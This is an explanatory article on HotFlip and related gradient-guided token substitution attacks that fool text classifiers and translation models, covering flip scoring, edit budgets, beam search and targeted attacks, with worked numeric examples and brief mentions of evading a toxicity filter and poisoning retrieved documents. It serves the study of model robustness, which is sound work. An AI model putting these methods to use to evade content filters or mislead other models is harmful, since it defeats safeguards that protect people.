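# HotFlip and gradient-guided token substitution attacks on text models, and how their success is measured

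## What a token substitution attack is

A token substitution attack replaces a few characters, words or pieces of words in a text so that a model processing it makes a mistake. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which changing one letter is enough. The researchers had trained a neural network to sort news items into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology (Sci/Tech). It classified an item about the South African township of Soweto marking its hundredth birthday "in a mood of optimism" as World, with 57% confidence. When the researchers changed "mood" to "mooP", the network classified the item as Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence. A second item, about the British politician Gordon Brown, went from World at 75% to Business at 94% when "opposition" became "oBposition".

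Researchers call inputs like the altered Soweto item adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defined them as ordinary inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The intention matters, because when Ebrahimi and colleagues tested an attack that tried random characters, it fooled the network much less often than their own search did. Researchers usually score an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which it reaches its goal, but they disagree about what should count.

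An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific one. The Soweto attack was untargeted because the letter was chosen to make the right answer less likely, not to produce the Sci/Tech label that resulted. With only two classes, the distinction disappears because lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other.

HotFlip also assumes an attacker with white-box access, who knows the model's parameters (the numbers fixed by training) and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a stricter definition, in which a white-box attacker also knows the training data. It calls an attacker who has the model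 and its parameters but not the data "gray-box". HotFlip doesn't use the training data during the attack, so under NIST's definition it needs somewhat less than white-box access. The literature on text attacks still calls it white-box.

Vassilev and colleagues justify studying white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. These attacks also matter in practice, although few attackers have the parameters of somebody else's commercial system. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has white-box access to it, and adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an attacker can build one on a substitute model and use it against another.

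### What the model receives

Software splits a text into tokens, the units that a model processes. A token is a single character for the news classifier in *HotFlip*, a word for some other models, and a piece of a word for most present-day language models. A model's vocabulary, $V$, is the full list of tokens it can process.

The simplest way to represent a token as input to a network is a one-hot vector, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the current token's entry and 0 everywhere else. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at some position (a *flip*) moves the 1 from entry $a$ to entry $b$ and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

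One-hot vectors don't show which tokens are similar, so the network first replaces each one with an embedding, a shorter list of numbers learned in training. The embeddings are the rows of the embedding matrix $E$, one per token. Multiplying the one-hot vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by the matrix, $e_i = E^{\top} x_i$, selects the row for that token. The news classifier used 25 numbers per character. An earlier film-review classifier, discussed below, used 128 numbers for each of the 10,000 words in its dictionary.

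The loss, $J(x, y)$, measures how badly the model does on input $x$ when the correct answer is $y$. For a classifier, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. The model gives World a probability of 57% for the original Soweto item, so the loss is about 0.56. When the probability of Sci/Tech rises to 95%, World has at most 5%, and the loss is at least 3.0.

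The gradient lists, for each number in some set, how fast the loss would change if that number changed slightly. Training takes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the input to raise the loss. Computing the whole gradient takes only one forward pass through the model and one backward pass (backpropagation).

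### Why the image method fails on text

For images, that gradient is nearly all an attacker needs. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the targeted version alongside it: compute the loss for the class $t$ that the attacker wants, and subtract the step instead of adding it. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues used the untargeted version to turn a photograph of a panda into one that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled a gibbon. Their $\epsilon$ was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

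Such tiny steps work because their effects add up across many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the unit's output by $\epsilon m n$, so the total effect grows with $n$ even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$. A 224 by 224 pixel colour picture contains about 150,000 numbers, so steps of 0.007 can raise the output by roughly a thousand times $m$.

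This method does not carry over directly to text. An attacker can take the gradient with respect to the embeddings and move each one by $\epsilon$, but the resulting embeddings don't correspond to any text. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "d" at (0.20, 0.50) and its nearest neighbour "t" at (0.60, 0.10). A step of 0.01 in each coordinate might move "d" to (0.21, 0.49), which is not the embedding of any character. Rounding to the nearest character gives "d" again, so the attack changes nothing. To reach "t" by rounding, the step has to exceed 0.2 in each coordinate, which is twenty times as far, and a gradient computed at the starting point is a less reliable guide at that distance.

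Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) describe the difficulty in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*: "the set of legitimate word embeddings is finite". Their film-review model had 10,000 word embeddings in a 128-dimensional space, so almost all points in that space correspond to no word. Perturbing embeddings is still useful in training, but it produces no actual adversarial text, as Ebrahimi and colleagues remarked of an earlier method that added noise to word embeddings.

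HotFlip avoids the problem by differentiating the loss with respect to the one-hot vectors. Each entry in a one-hot vector corresponds to a real character, so the gradient has one value for each possible character at each position. The attacker uses these values to estimate, to first order, how each flip would change the loss.

### Why the attack needs explicit limits

The image literature has a fairly clear notion of an imperceptible change. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range from dark to light, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no rational reason to respond differently to two images that differ by less than this. Text has no such threshold, because readers can always see a flip, and the only question is whether they mind it.

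Distance measures used for images do not help much with text. Every flip of a one-hot vector has the same size, a straight-line distance of $\sqrt{2}$, because one entry falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1. By this measure, in a model that reads words, swapping "good" for "great" is as large a change as swapping "good" for "bad". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, raise the same problem with counting altered positions, since two edits with equal counts can preserve the meaning or reverse it. They add that the largest-change measure behind the gradient sign method can be impossible to compute for text, because a misspelt word may be missing from the dictionary and so have no vector.

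The main concern is that a substitution can change the text's meaning, and with it the correct answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that if an attacker changes "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie", the model *should* give a different answer, so doing so is not an error. An image attacker can avoid this problem by keeping the perturbation size $\epsilon$ small, but a text attacker has to write rules to limit which substitutions are allowed.

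The two main kinds of rules are edit budgets and substitution constraints. An edit budget limits how many tokens may change. In the attack on the news classifier, the limit was 10% of the characters in the item. A substitution constraint limits which replacements are acceptable. The news attack allowed a change only if the resulting word was not in the vocabulary, because readers can recover the original meaning more easily from a non-word than from a wrong word. Changing "mood" to "mooP" is therefore allowed, while changing it to "moon" presumably is not, since "moon" is a real word with a different meaning. Attacks on models that read whole words can't rely on misspellings, so they need stricter rules about similarity of meaning.

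Researchers choose all these limits themselves. The same method will succeed more often against the same model if the budget or the constraint is looser, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the limits used.

### Attacks on text before HotFlip

People were evading text classifiers well before anyone used gradients to do it. Vassilev and colleagues trace early evasion attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and then to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and separately Lowd and Meek, showed that adversarial examples exist for the linear classifiers in spam filters. The simplest linear filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Swapping one word for another changes the score by exactly the difference between their weights, so an attacker who knows the weights can find the best swap by comparing them. In a neural network, the effect of a word depends on the words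 around it, so an attacker can't choose the best swap from a fixed list of word weights.

In 2013, two groups, one led by Szegedy and the other by Biggio, independently used gradients to find adversarial inputs, and Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example". Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a one-step method in 2014. In April 2016, Papernot and colleagues extended gradient-based attacks to text. They attacked a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward.

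Because only a finite set of embeddings correspond to words, the attack substitutes whole words. It picks a word in the review and computes, for each of the 128 numbers in the word's embedding, whether an increase or a decrease would lower the model's confidence in its current answer. It then searches the dictionary for the word whose embedding differs from the current one in the pattern closest to those increases and decreases, and substitutes that word. It repeats this with other words until the answer changes. In the review "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night," the attack replaced "I" with "Excellent", and the network classified the review as positive.

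The attack succeeded on all 2,000 reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words out of 71.06, or about 13%. But the experiment provides little evidence about new text, because all the reviews came from the training set, on which the model was 100% accurate, compared with 78.21% on reviews it had not seen. The substitutes also tended to be strongly positive words inserted without regard to grammar, a problem Papernot and colleagues left for future work. The matching rule used only the direction of each change, not its size, so the chosen word may not be the one for which the gradient predicts the greatest damage.

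Wang and colleagues also submitted the "Excellent" review to ParallelDots, a commercial sentiment service, and its classification changed from negative to positive there too. The word was chosen using the gradients of a small research model.

Other researchers used misspellings instead of gradients. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite two such studies. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues showed that adding spaces or dots between characters could drastically change the scores of Perspective, Google's tool for rating the toxicity of comments. Belinkov and Bisk found that character-level translation systems were overly sensitive to random changes such as keyboard typos. These attacks need no access to the model's parameters. But Belinkov and Bisk altered every word in a sentence, and Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to know how much damage an attacker could do with only a few changes. That requires some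 way to tell which edits will be effective before making them.

### Where the attack sits in the NIST taxonomy

Security researchers classify these attacks as evasion. Vassilev and colleagues use the term for attacks that alter an input to change the prediction of a model already in use. Tampering with the training data or the parameters is poisoning, and extracting information about either is a privacy attack. Vassilev and colleagues also say that evasion is difficult for text mainly because text is discrete and an adversarial example has to preserve the original text's meaning.

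Wang and colleagues distinguish between evasion attacks on text that alter characters, those that alter words, and those that add whole sentences. Token substitution covers the first two, as well as attacks that alter the pieces of words that current models take as input.

The 2025 taxonomy separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI, such as chatbots. Its index lists evasion only for predictive systems, and the nearest entry for generative systems is prompt injection. A search that swaps tokens to raise or lower a loss can target either kind of model, so the same technique may have a different name depending on the target.

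NIST is now revising this vocabulary. On November 9, 2026, it released a draft successor by Hamin and four co-authors (2026), also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence, and includes a new index of these attacks. It also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the earlier edition used "AI". Evasion is still among its keywords. The comment period runs until December 18, 2026, and the March 2025 definitions remain the latest final ones until NIST finalizes the draft.

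## Scoring every possible replacement with one gradient

Most flips have very little effect. Ebrahimi (2018), in a doctoral dissertation that expands on *HotFlip*, compares the change from "mood" to "mooP" in the Soweto item with a change from "township" to "townshiq". Both flips alter one letter and produce a non-word, but after the second, the classifier still labeled the text World, and its confidence fell only from 57% to 52%. The loss rose by about 0.09 with "townshiq" and by at least 2.4 with "mooP".

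HotFlip runs the model forward once and backward once on the unaltered text, then uses the resulting gradient to estimate how damaging each possible character flip would be. A text of $L$ characters over an alphabet of $|V|$ allows $L(|V|-1)$ flips, and testing them all would take a separate run of the model for each. In one sample that Ebrahimi used for timing, the sentences averaged 44 characters and the alphabet had 80, so choosing a single edit by testing every flip would take about 3,500 runs.

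### A flip as a direction

The derivation treats the loss as a function of the one-hot vectors, but in practice a program gets an embedding by looking up a row of the embedding matrix, and a lookup has no derivative. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain the usual solution, which is to multiply the one-hot vector by the matrix. This gives the same row, and multiplication has a derivative. It also works for vectors that aren't one-hot, such as one with 0.5 at "d" and 0.5 at "P". No text corresponds to that vector, but the network can still process it, so the loss has a slope between one character and another.

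Suppose position $i$ holds token $a$ and the attacker is considering token $b$. The difference between the new input and the old one is a vector with zeros at every other position and, at position $i$,

$$v = (0, \dots, 0, \underbrace{-1}_{a}, 0, \dots, 0, \underbrace{+1}_{b}, 0, \dots, 0).$$

Now imagine making the flip gradually, by moving from $x$ to $x + \lambda v$ as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. At 0 the text is unchanged, at 1 the flip is complete, and everything in between is a blend. The directional derivative is the slope of the loss at the very start of this path:

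$$\nabla_v J(x, y) = \nabla_x J(x, y)^{\top} v = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

Only two terms remain because $v$ has only two nonzero entries. The first is the rate at which the loss rises as the input's entry for $b$ increases. The second is the same rate for $a$, subtracted because the substitution removes $a$.

If the slope stayed the same along the whole path, this difference would equal the true change in the loss. In general the slope varies, so the difference is a first-order estimate, the linear term of a Taylor expansion. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, put the two quantities side by side:

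$$J(x + v, y) - J(x, y) \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

Computing the exact change in loss takes a forward pass for each flip, but a single backward pass is enough to estimate the change for every flip. HotFlip then picks the position and replacement token with the largest estimated increase in loss.

### The same score in terms of embeddings

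Most later work writes the score differently, in terms of embeddings. Let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the rows of the embedding matrix $E$ for the two tokens, and let $\nabla_{e_i} J$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. Since $e_i = E^{\top} x_i$, raising entry $b$ of the one-hot vector by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\delta e_b$ to the embedding. By the chain rule,

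$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} = e_b \cdot \nabla_{e_i} J,$$

and the same holds for $a$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{score}(i, b) = (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} J.$$

This is the same number as before. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, derive it directly by expanding the loss around a translation model's word vectors. *CamoDocs* (2026) derives it the same way for an attack that plants poisoned documents where a language model will retrieve them.

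In the embedding form, the vector $e_b - e_a$ is the jump from the old embedding to the new one, and the score is large when the jump is long and points in the direction where the loss rises most steeply. Papernot and colleagues' earlier rule used only the signs of the jump and the gradient. Oddly, Michel and colleagues found that their own attacks worked better when they kept only the sign of the gradient, though they still used the full jump.

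The derivation doesn't depend on what a token is, so the formula works for characters, words and pieces of words. Michel and colleagues point out a difficulty with pieces of words. After a flip, the software may split the altered text in different places, and the model then receives tokens that the attacker never scored. They joined the pieces back into text and split it again before testing it, so the attacker at least measures the effect of the text the model will actually receive.

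Some models have no fixed table of word embeddings to search, such as ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes each word's embedding from the sentence around it. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), a toolkit for explaining the predictions of language-processing models, builds a substitute table. It passes the words of a training set through ELMo and saves the output of the last layer that doesn't depend on context. The gradient still flows back through the layers that use context, so the score takes the rest of the sentence into account. Building the table can take a lot of time and memory, and AllenNLP's documentation gives a default cap of 5,000 words, which limits the attack to replacements among those words.

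### One matrix product for the whole vocabulary

The backward pass produces a gradient for every position at once. Stack these as the rows of a matrix $G$, with one row for each of the $n$ positions and one column for each of the $d$ numbers in an embedding. The product

$$S = E\,G^{\top}$$

has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every position, and its entry for token $b$ and position $i$ is $e_b \cdot \nabla_{e_i} J$. To turn these entries into scores, the attacker subtracts from each column the entry for the token that is already there. TextAttack, an open-source Python library of attacks on text models, implements HotFlip in this way. It also rules out the padding token, which only fills empty space, and skips any candidate that isn't a single word containing letters.

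The product takes little computation by the standards of a neural network. The word-level translation models that Michel and colleagues attacked had a vocabulary of 40,000, and one of them used embeddings of 300 numbers. For that model and a 20-word sentence, $S$ would have 800,000 entries and would take 240 million multiplications to compute. Michel and colleagues say the product takes no more computation than the step in which a translation model scores every word in its vocabulary as a possible output. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found that it took less computation than a forward pass for every model they considered. Finding the best flip for the 20-word sentence by exact search would take about 800,000 forward passes.

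Ebrahimi timed both approaches on the sample of 44-character sentences. When one flip was enough to cause an error, the exact search took an average of 10.3 seconds to find it, and the gradient search took 0.11 seconds. But the exact search broke 59% of the sentences with a single flip, compared with 34% for the gradient search, even though the gradient search kept ten candidate texts at each step and the exact search kept five. So the flip with the highest score is often good but not the best available.

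### A two-word example

A model small enough to work by hand shows where the estimate goes wrong and where it doesn't. Take a vocabulary of four words with two-number embeddings:

- good: (2, 0)
- film: (0, 1)
- fine: (1, 0)
- dull: (−1, 0.5)

The model classifies reviews as positive or negative. It adds the word embeddings, takes the first coordinate of the sum as the positive score $z$, and converts $z$ to a probability with the logistic function, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$.

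For the review "good film", the sum is (2, 1), so $z = 2$ and $p = 0.881$. The correct answer is positive, so the loss is $-\ln 0.881 = 0.127$.

The slope of this loss with respect to $z$ is $-(1 - p) = -0.119$. Only the first coordinate of an embedding affects $z$, so the gradient with respect to the embedding is (−0.119, 0). It is the same at both positions because the model adds the two words' embeddings. Multiplying the embedding table by this gradient gives −0.238 for "good", 0 for "film", −0.119 for "fine" and +0.119 for "dull".

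Replacing "good" with "dull" therefore scores $0.119 - (-0.238) = 0.358$, allowing for rounding. The embedding form gives the same answer, since the jump is (−3, 0.5) and its dot product with (−0.119, 0) is 0.358. Here are all six possible flips:

| Flip | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss | New probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| good → dull | +0.358 | +1.186 | 0.27 |
| good → film | +0.238 | +0.566 | 0.50 |
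| good → fine | +0.119 | +0.186 | 0.73 |
| film → dull | +0.119 | +0.186 | 0.73 |
| film → fine | −0.119 | −0.078 | 0.95 |
| film → good | −0.238 | −0.109 | 0.98 |

The estimated sizes are wrong. The estimate is less than a third of the true change for good → dull and more than twice the true change for film → good. It uses the starting slope for the whole distance, but the slope changes along the way. The model starts out confident, on a nearly flat stretch of the loss curve, where the slope is −0.119 at $z = 2$. By the time "dull" has brought $z$ down to −1, the slope is −0.731, about six times as steep.

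The scores still rank the replacements correctly, and an attacker who wants to pick one flip needs only the ranking. The ranking is always correct in this model because each score is 0.119 times the drop in $z$, and the loss always rises when $z$ falls. In a real network, the ranking can be wrong because the effect of a new word depends on the words around it and can change direction partway along the path.

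However, the score doesn't measure meaning. "Dull film" really is a negative review, so the attacker has to rule out good → dull separately before choosing the best remaining flip. "Fine film" would satisfy a rule requiring similar meaning, but the model still assigns a 73% probability to the review being positive. With good → dull ruled out, no single flip in this tiny vocabulary changes the model's answer to negative.

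### Choosing the position

Ebrahimi and colleagues choose the position and the replacement together by taking the largest score in the whole table. Michel and colleagues do the same, and so does TextAttack, which flattens its table into one list and sorts it. For "good film", this replaces "good" with "dull".

Subtracting the current token's entry can change which replacement scores highest across positions. Without it, "dull" would score 0.119 in place of either "good" or "film", and the attacker would have no reason to prefer replacing "good", although this does over six times as much damage as replacing "film". Within one position, the subtraction doesn't affect the ranking because it shifts every candidate's score by the same amount, so *CamoDocs* drops it and ranks the candidates for a given token by $e_b \cdot \nabla_{e_i} J$ alone.

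AllenNLP's implementation first finds the token whose gradient has the largest norm (its length as a vector), then uses the first-order estimate only to choose that token's replacement. It repeats this until the prediction changes, and never flips the same position twice. By default it does not change punctuation or control tokens. In the toolkit's demonstration, a sentiment classifier rates "an interesting story about two lovers, I would recommend it to anyone!" as positive, and replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" changes the rating to negative.

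The gradient's norm measures how fast the loss would rise if the embedding could move in any direction at all. An attacker has far less freedom than this, since the embedding can only jump to one of the other rows in the table. The norm puts a ceiling on the score:

$$(e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} J \le \lVert e_b - e_a \rVert \, \lVert \nabla_{e_i} J \rVert.$$

A position can have a large gradient even when no replacement token lies in a useful direction. In the example above, the two gradients have the same norm, so the two-stage method cannot choose between them. Suppose the model now multiplies the second word's embedding by 1.1 before adding. The probability for "good film" stays the same, because the first coordinate of "film" is 0, but the gradient at "film" becomes 10% longer, so the two-stage method replaces "film". The best replacement there is "dull", which raises the actual loss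 by 0.214 and leaves the answer positive. The joint method still replaces "good" with "dull", which raises the loss by 1.186.

The two-stage method probably makes the most sense as part of *AllenNLP Interpret*, which Wallace and colleagues built to explain predictions. The toolkit's saliency maps also use the norm of the gradient to show which words matter most to a prediction. A two-stage attack changes a word that such a map would highlight, which makes the two kinds of explanation easier to compare. The method also saves some work by scoring the vocabulary at only one position, but this matters less because the full table takes little compute. Choosing the position and the replacement together is better justified when the goal is to do the most damage per flip.

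This difference matters when interpreting published results. Two experiments can both report a "HotFlip" attack with the same budget and constraints, yet produce different edits because their code selects positions differently.

### Insertions and deletions

HotFlip can also score inserting or deleting a letter by treating the edit as one or more flips. The character model gives each word a fixed number of slots, $n$, and pads the unused ones. Inserting a letter pushes the later letters one slot to the right, and each slot whose contents change counts as one flip.

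Ebrahimi and colleagues list an edit that turns "past" into "pas!t". This insertion takes two flips, because the fourth slot changes from "t" to "!" and the fifth changes from padding to "t". Deleting a letter shifts the letters after it to the left. Dropping the "o" from "actor" to make "actr" also takes two flips, from "o" to "r" and from "r" to padding. Dropping the first letter of "lowered" takes seven, because all seven slots change.

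The estimate for the whole edit is the sum of the estimates for its flips. Write $c_k$ for the character that slot $k$ of the word held before the edit, and $s_k(c \to c')$ for the score of flipping $c$ to $c'$ in that slot. Inserting $b$ at slot $j$ then scores

$$s_j(c_j \to b) + \sum_{k=j+1}^{n} s_k(c_k \to c_{k-1}),$$

because every later slot takes over the character from the slot to its left. The formula assumes at least one slot of padding at the end of the word, or the last letter would have nowhere to go.

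A sum of seven differences can be large just because it has seven terms, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide each edit's vector by its length. Every flip contributes one −1 and one +1, so an edit made of $N$ flips has length $\sqrt{2N}$. Suppose each of the seven flips in the "owered" deletion has an estimate of 0.1, and a single flip elsewhere has an estimate of 0.3. The deletion has the higher raw total, 0.7 against 0.3. After division by $\sqrt{14}$ and $\sqrt{2}$, the scores are 0.19 for the deletion and 0.21 for the single flip, so the single flip ranks higher.

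The raw sum predicts how much the loss will rise, while the normalised sum predicts the rise per unit of distance moved, which penalises edits that shift many letters. The penalty is defensible because adding up the separate estimates ignores interactions between the flips, and a longer chain leaves more room for them. In practice the choice seems to matter little. Ebrahimi tried dividing by $\sqrt{2N}$ and by $2N$ (the sum of the absolute values of the entries), and reports that normalising "had little impact".

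In the attack on the news classifier, about 80% of the chosen edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions two to one. Insertions and deletions are also $n$ times slower to generate, because each requires a sum over the slots of a word. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore left them out when generating adversarial examples for training.

A follow-up paper, *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018), added the swap, which exchanges two neighbouring letters and so consists of two flips. These constructions suit character models with fixed slots for each word. In a model that reads the text as one sequence of tokens, an insertion would shift every later token, so the chain of flips would run to the end of the text.

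### Aiming at a chosen answer

So far the attacker has been raising the loss for the correct answer. To get a particular wrong answer $t$, the attacker computes the loss as though $t$ were correct and looks for the flip that lowers it the most:

$$\underset{i,\,b}{\arg\min}\ (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} J(x, t).$$

The label inside the loss and the direction of the search have both changed. Wallace and colleagues use this minimum in their trigger search, but apply it to each position in turn. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou maximise $-J(x, t)$, which is equivalent to minimising $J(x, t)$ and lets them reuse their existing code.

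With two classes, the new calculation gives the same order of preference as the old one, because every score is the earlier one multiplied by about −7.4. For "good film" and the target "negative", the loss starts at 2.127 and the gradient at each word is (0.881, 0). The score for good → dull is −2.642 and the score for good → fine is −0.881, while the true changes are −1.814 and −0.814. The new estimate overstates the effect of "dull", which the old one understated, because the loss for the negative label starts on the steep part of its curve.

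With more than two classes, the best flip can differ between untargeted and targeted attacks. For example, a flip that moves the news classifier from World to Business succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted attack aimed at Sports.

Translation makes the difference larger still, since the possible outputs include every word in the target language. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou tried two kinds of attack on translation models. In a controlled attack, as they call it, the attacker tries to remove one chosen word from the translation by raising the loss for that word alone. Replacing the German name "Auguste" with "Afuiguste" changed "Augustine" to "Rutgers" in one model's output. In a targeted attack, the attacker also specifies the word that should appear instead. Several edits that turned "Psychotherapeut" into "Psy6hothearpeiut" changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in the English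 output. The two attacks used the same scoring formula and differed only in the loss.

$J$ can be any quantity that has a gradient, even one that doesn't measure error. Cardoso and colleagues use the score to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They want to learn which inputs the feature responds to, and their calculation doesn't use the model's answers.

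## Searching for several edits under a limit

A single flip often fails. In Ebrahimi's timing test, no single flip could fool the classifier on 41% of the short sentences. To fool it on those, an attacker has to change several characters, and so needs a limit on the number of edits and a way to find edits that work well together.

### Counting edits

The simplest budget limits the $L_0$ distance, also called the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length hold different tokens. A flip changes one position, so $r$ flips produce a text within $L_0$ distance $r$ of the original, as Ebrahimi and colleagues note. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for proving that a language model's answer will stay the same under small edits, uses the same distance.

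A budget can also be a share of the text's characters or words, which allows more edits in longer texts. With a 10% budget, an attacker may change 20 characters in a 200-character news item but only 5 in a 50-character headline.

The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024), "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" are each at distance 1 from "Hello", and "Haloo" is at distance 2.

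For a single flip, the $L_0$ and Levenshtein distances are both 1, but for an insertion they can differ greatly. Turning "past" into "pas!t" takes one insertion, for a Levenshtein distance of 1, but two flips in HotFlip's fixed slots, for an $L_0$ distance of 2. In a model that reads the text as one unbroken sequence, the insertion shifts every later character. If "past" came near the start of a 200-character item, the $L_0$ distance would probably be well over 100.

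Measuring edits as a share of the word has the same problem. Deleting the first letter of "lowered" changes 14% of the word by Levenshtein distance but 100% by HotFlip's slots. For a search that inserts and deletes as well as flips, the number of steps corresponds better to Levenshtein distance than to the number of changed slots, because each step adds at most 1 to that distance.

Some researchers leave out insertions and deletions. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) explains that a common technique for proving text classifiers robust assumes an input of fixed length, so it can handle only replacements. *AdaptDel* (2025) defines edit distance using whichever operations the researcher chooses to count. The distance can then depend on direction. If only deletions count, "Hello" can become "Helo" in one edit, but "Helo" can't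 become "Hello" in any number of edits.

The number of edits also depends on whether the limit counts words or characters. In one of HotFlip's word-level examples, "good" becomes "terrific", which is one word edit or eight character edits.

### Why single-flip scores don't add up

In a conference poster on HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues put the number of ways to flip $r$ characters in a text of length $L$ at roughly

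$$\frac{L!}{r!\,(L-r)!}\,|V|^r.$$

For 10 flips in 200 characters, with an alphabet of 70, there are about $6 \times 10^{34}$ combinations. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that finding the best one is NP-hard, even for some convex classifiers, which are usually easy to optimise. No known algorithm always solves the problem in time polynomial in the size of the input, and one is unlikely to exist.

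Choosing the best set of edits would be easy if the first-order estimate were exact at any distance. Lei and colleagues show that the total effect would then be the sum of one contribution per position. The attacker could find the best flip at each position and keep the $r$ flips with the largest contributions, using only one gradient computation.

But that gradient describes the original text, and each flip changes the context for the others. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "not bad" as positive. Changing "not" to "so" gives "so bad", and changing "bad" to "good" gives "not good", so either edit alone makes the review negative. Making both gives "so good", which is positive again. (These edits also change the right answer, so they would not count as an attack, but edits that preserve the meaning can interact in the same way.)

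The two-word film-review model from earlier shows the size of the error. Suppose the attacker replaces both words of "good film" with "dull". The original gradient gives estimates of 0.358 and 0.119, which add up to 0.477, but the loss rises by 2.000. Even the exact effects of the two flips, measured separately, add up to only 1.372. The second flip raises the loss more after the first than it would alone, because the model is no longer on the flat part of its loss curve.

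Lei and colleagues give two further reasons why attacks that rely on the linear estimate do poorly. Networks contain functions whose slope changes abruptly, such as the common ReLU. The embeddings of synonyms also may not be close together, so even a mild change of wording can change the embedding a lot.

### Greedy search and beam search

Greedy search computes a new gradient after every edit. The attacker runs the model forward and backward, applies the best flip, and repeats this on the altered text until the model makes a mistake or the attacker reaches the edit limit. Researchers still use HotFlip this way. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to a model's written reasoning, swapping one token at a time so that another model trained on the text will learn less from it.

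Lei and colleagues show that a greedy attack is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score when edits have diminishing returns. This property, called submodularity, means that an edit never helps more after other edits than it would have before them.

They proved that the property holds for two simplified networks: a convolutional one without the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and a recurrent one whose hidden state is a single number. The guarantee also seems to need exact scores, whereas HotFlip ranks flips by estimates. The softmax matters in the film-review model, where replacing "film" with "dull" raises the loss by 0.186 on its own but by 0.814 after the other flip, so the returns increase. Without the logistic function, which is the two-class softmax, each flip would always lower the score by the same amount, and greedy search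 would find the best pair.

When returns increase, greedy search can miss a good pair of edits because neither looks promising alone. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several candidate texts at once. HotFlip's version keeps $b$ of them, the beam width, and works as follows:

1. Run the model forward and backward on each text in the beam.
2. Estimate the effect of every flip from each text, and add it to the score which that text has already built up.
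3. Keep the $b$ sequences of flips with the highest totals, and repeat from the new texts.

The cumulative score of a sequence of $r$ flips, with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_r$, adds up their first-order estimates:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{r} \nabla_{v_k} J(x_{k-1}, y).$$

Here $x_0$ is the original text and $x_k$ is the text after the first $k$ flips, so each term uses a new gradient. In the film-review example, recomputing the gradient after the first flip raises the estimate for the second flip from 0.119 to 0.731, and the total from 0.477 to 1.089. The total is still below the true rise of 2.000 because it includes the error in the first estimate.

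In their follow-up on translation, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou removed this leftover error. Before the attacker considers a second flip, the model has already run on the text with the first flip, so the exact loss for that text is known. They ranked each candidate by this exact loss plus the estimate for the next flip only. In the example, this predicts a final loss of 2.044, and the true value is 2.127. They report that the new ranking worked better than summing the gradients, and it needs no extra passes through the model.

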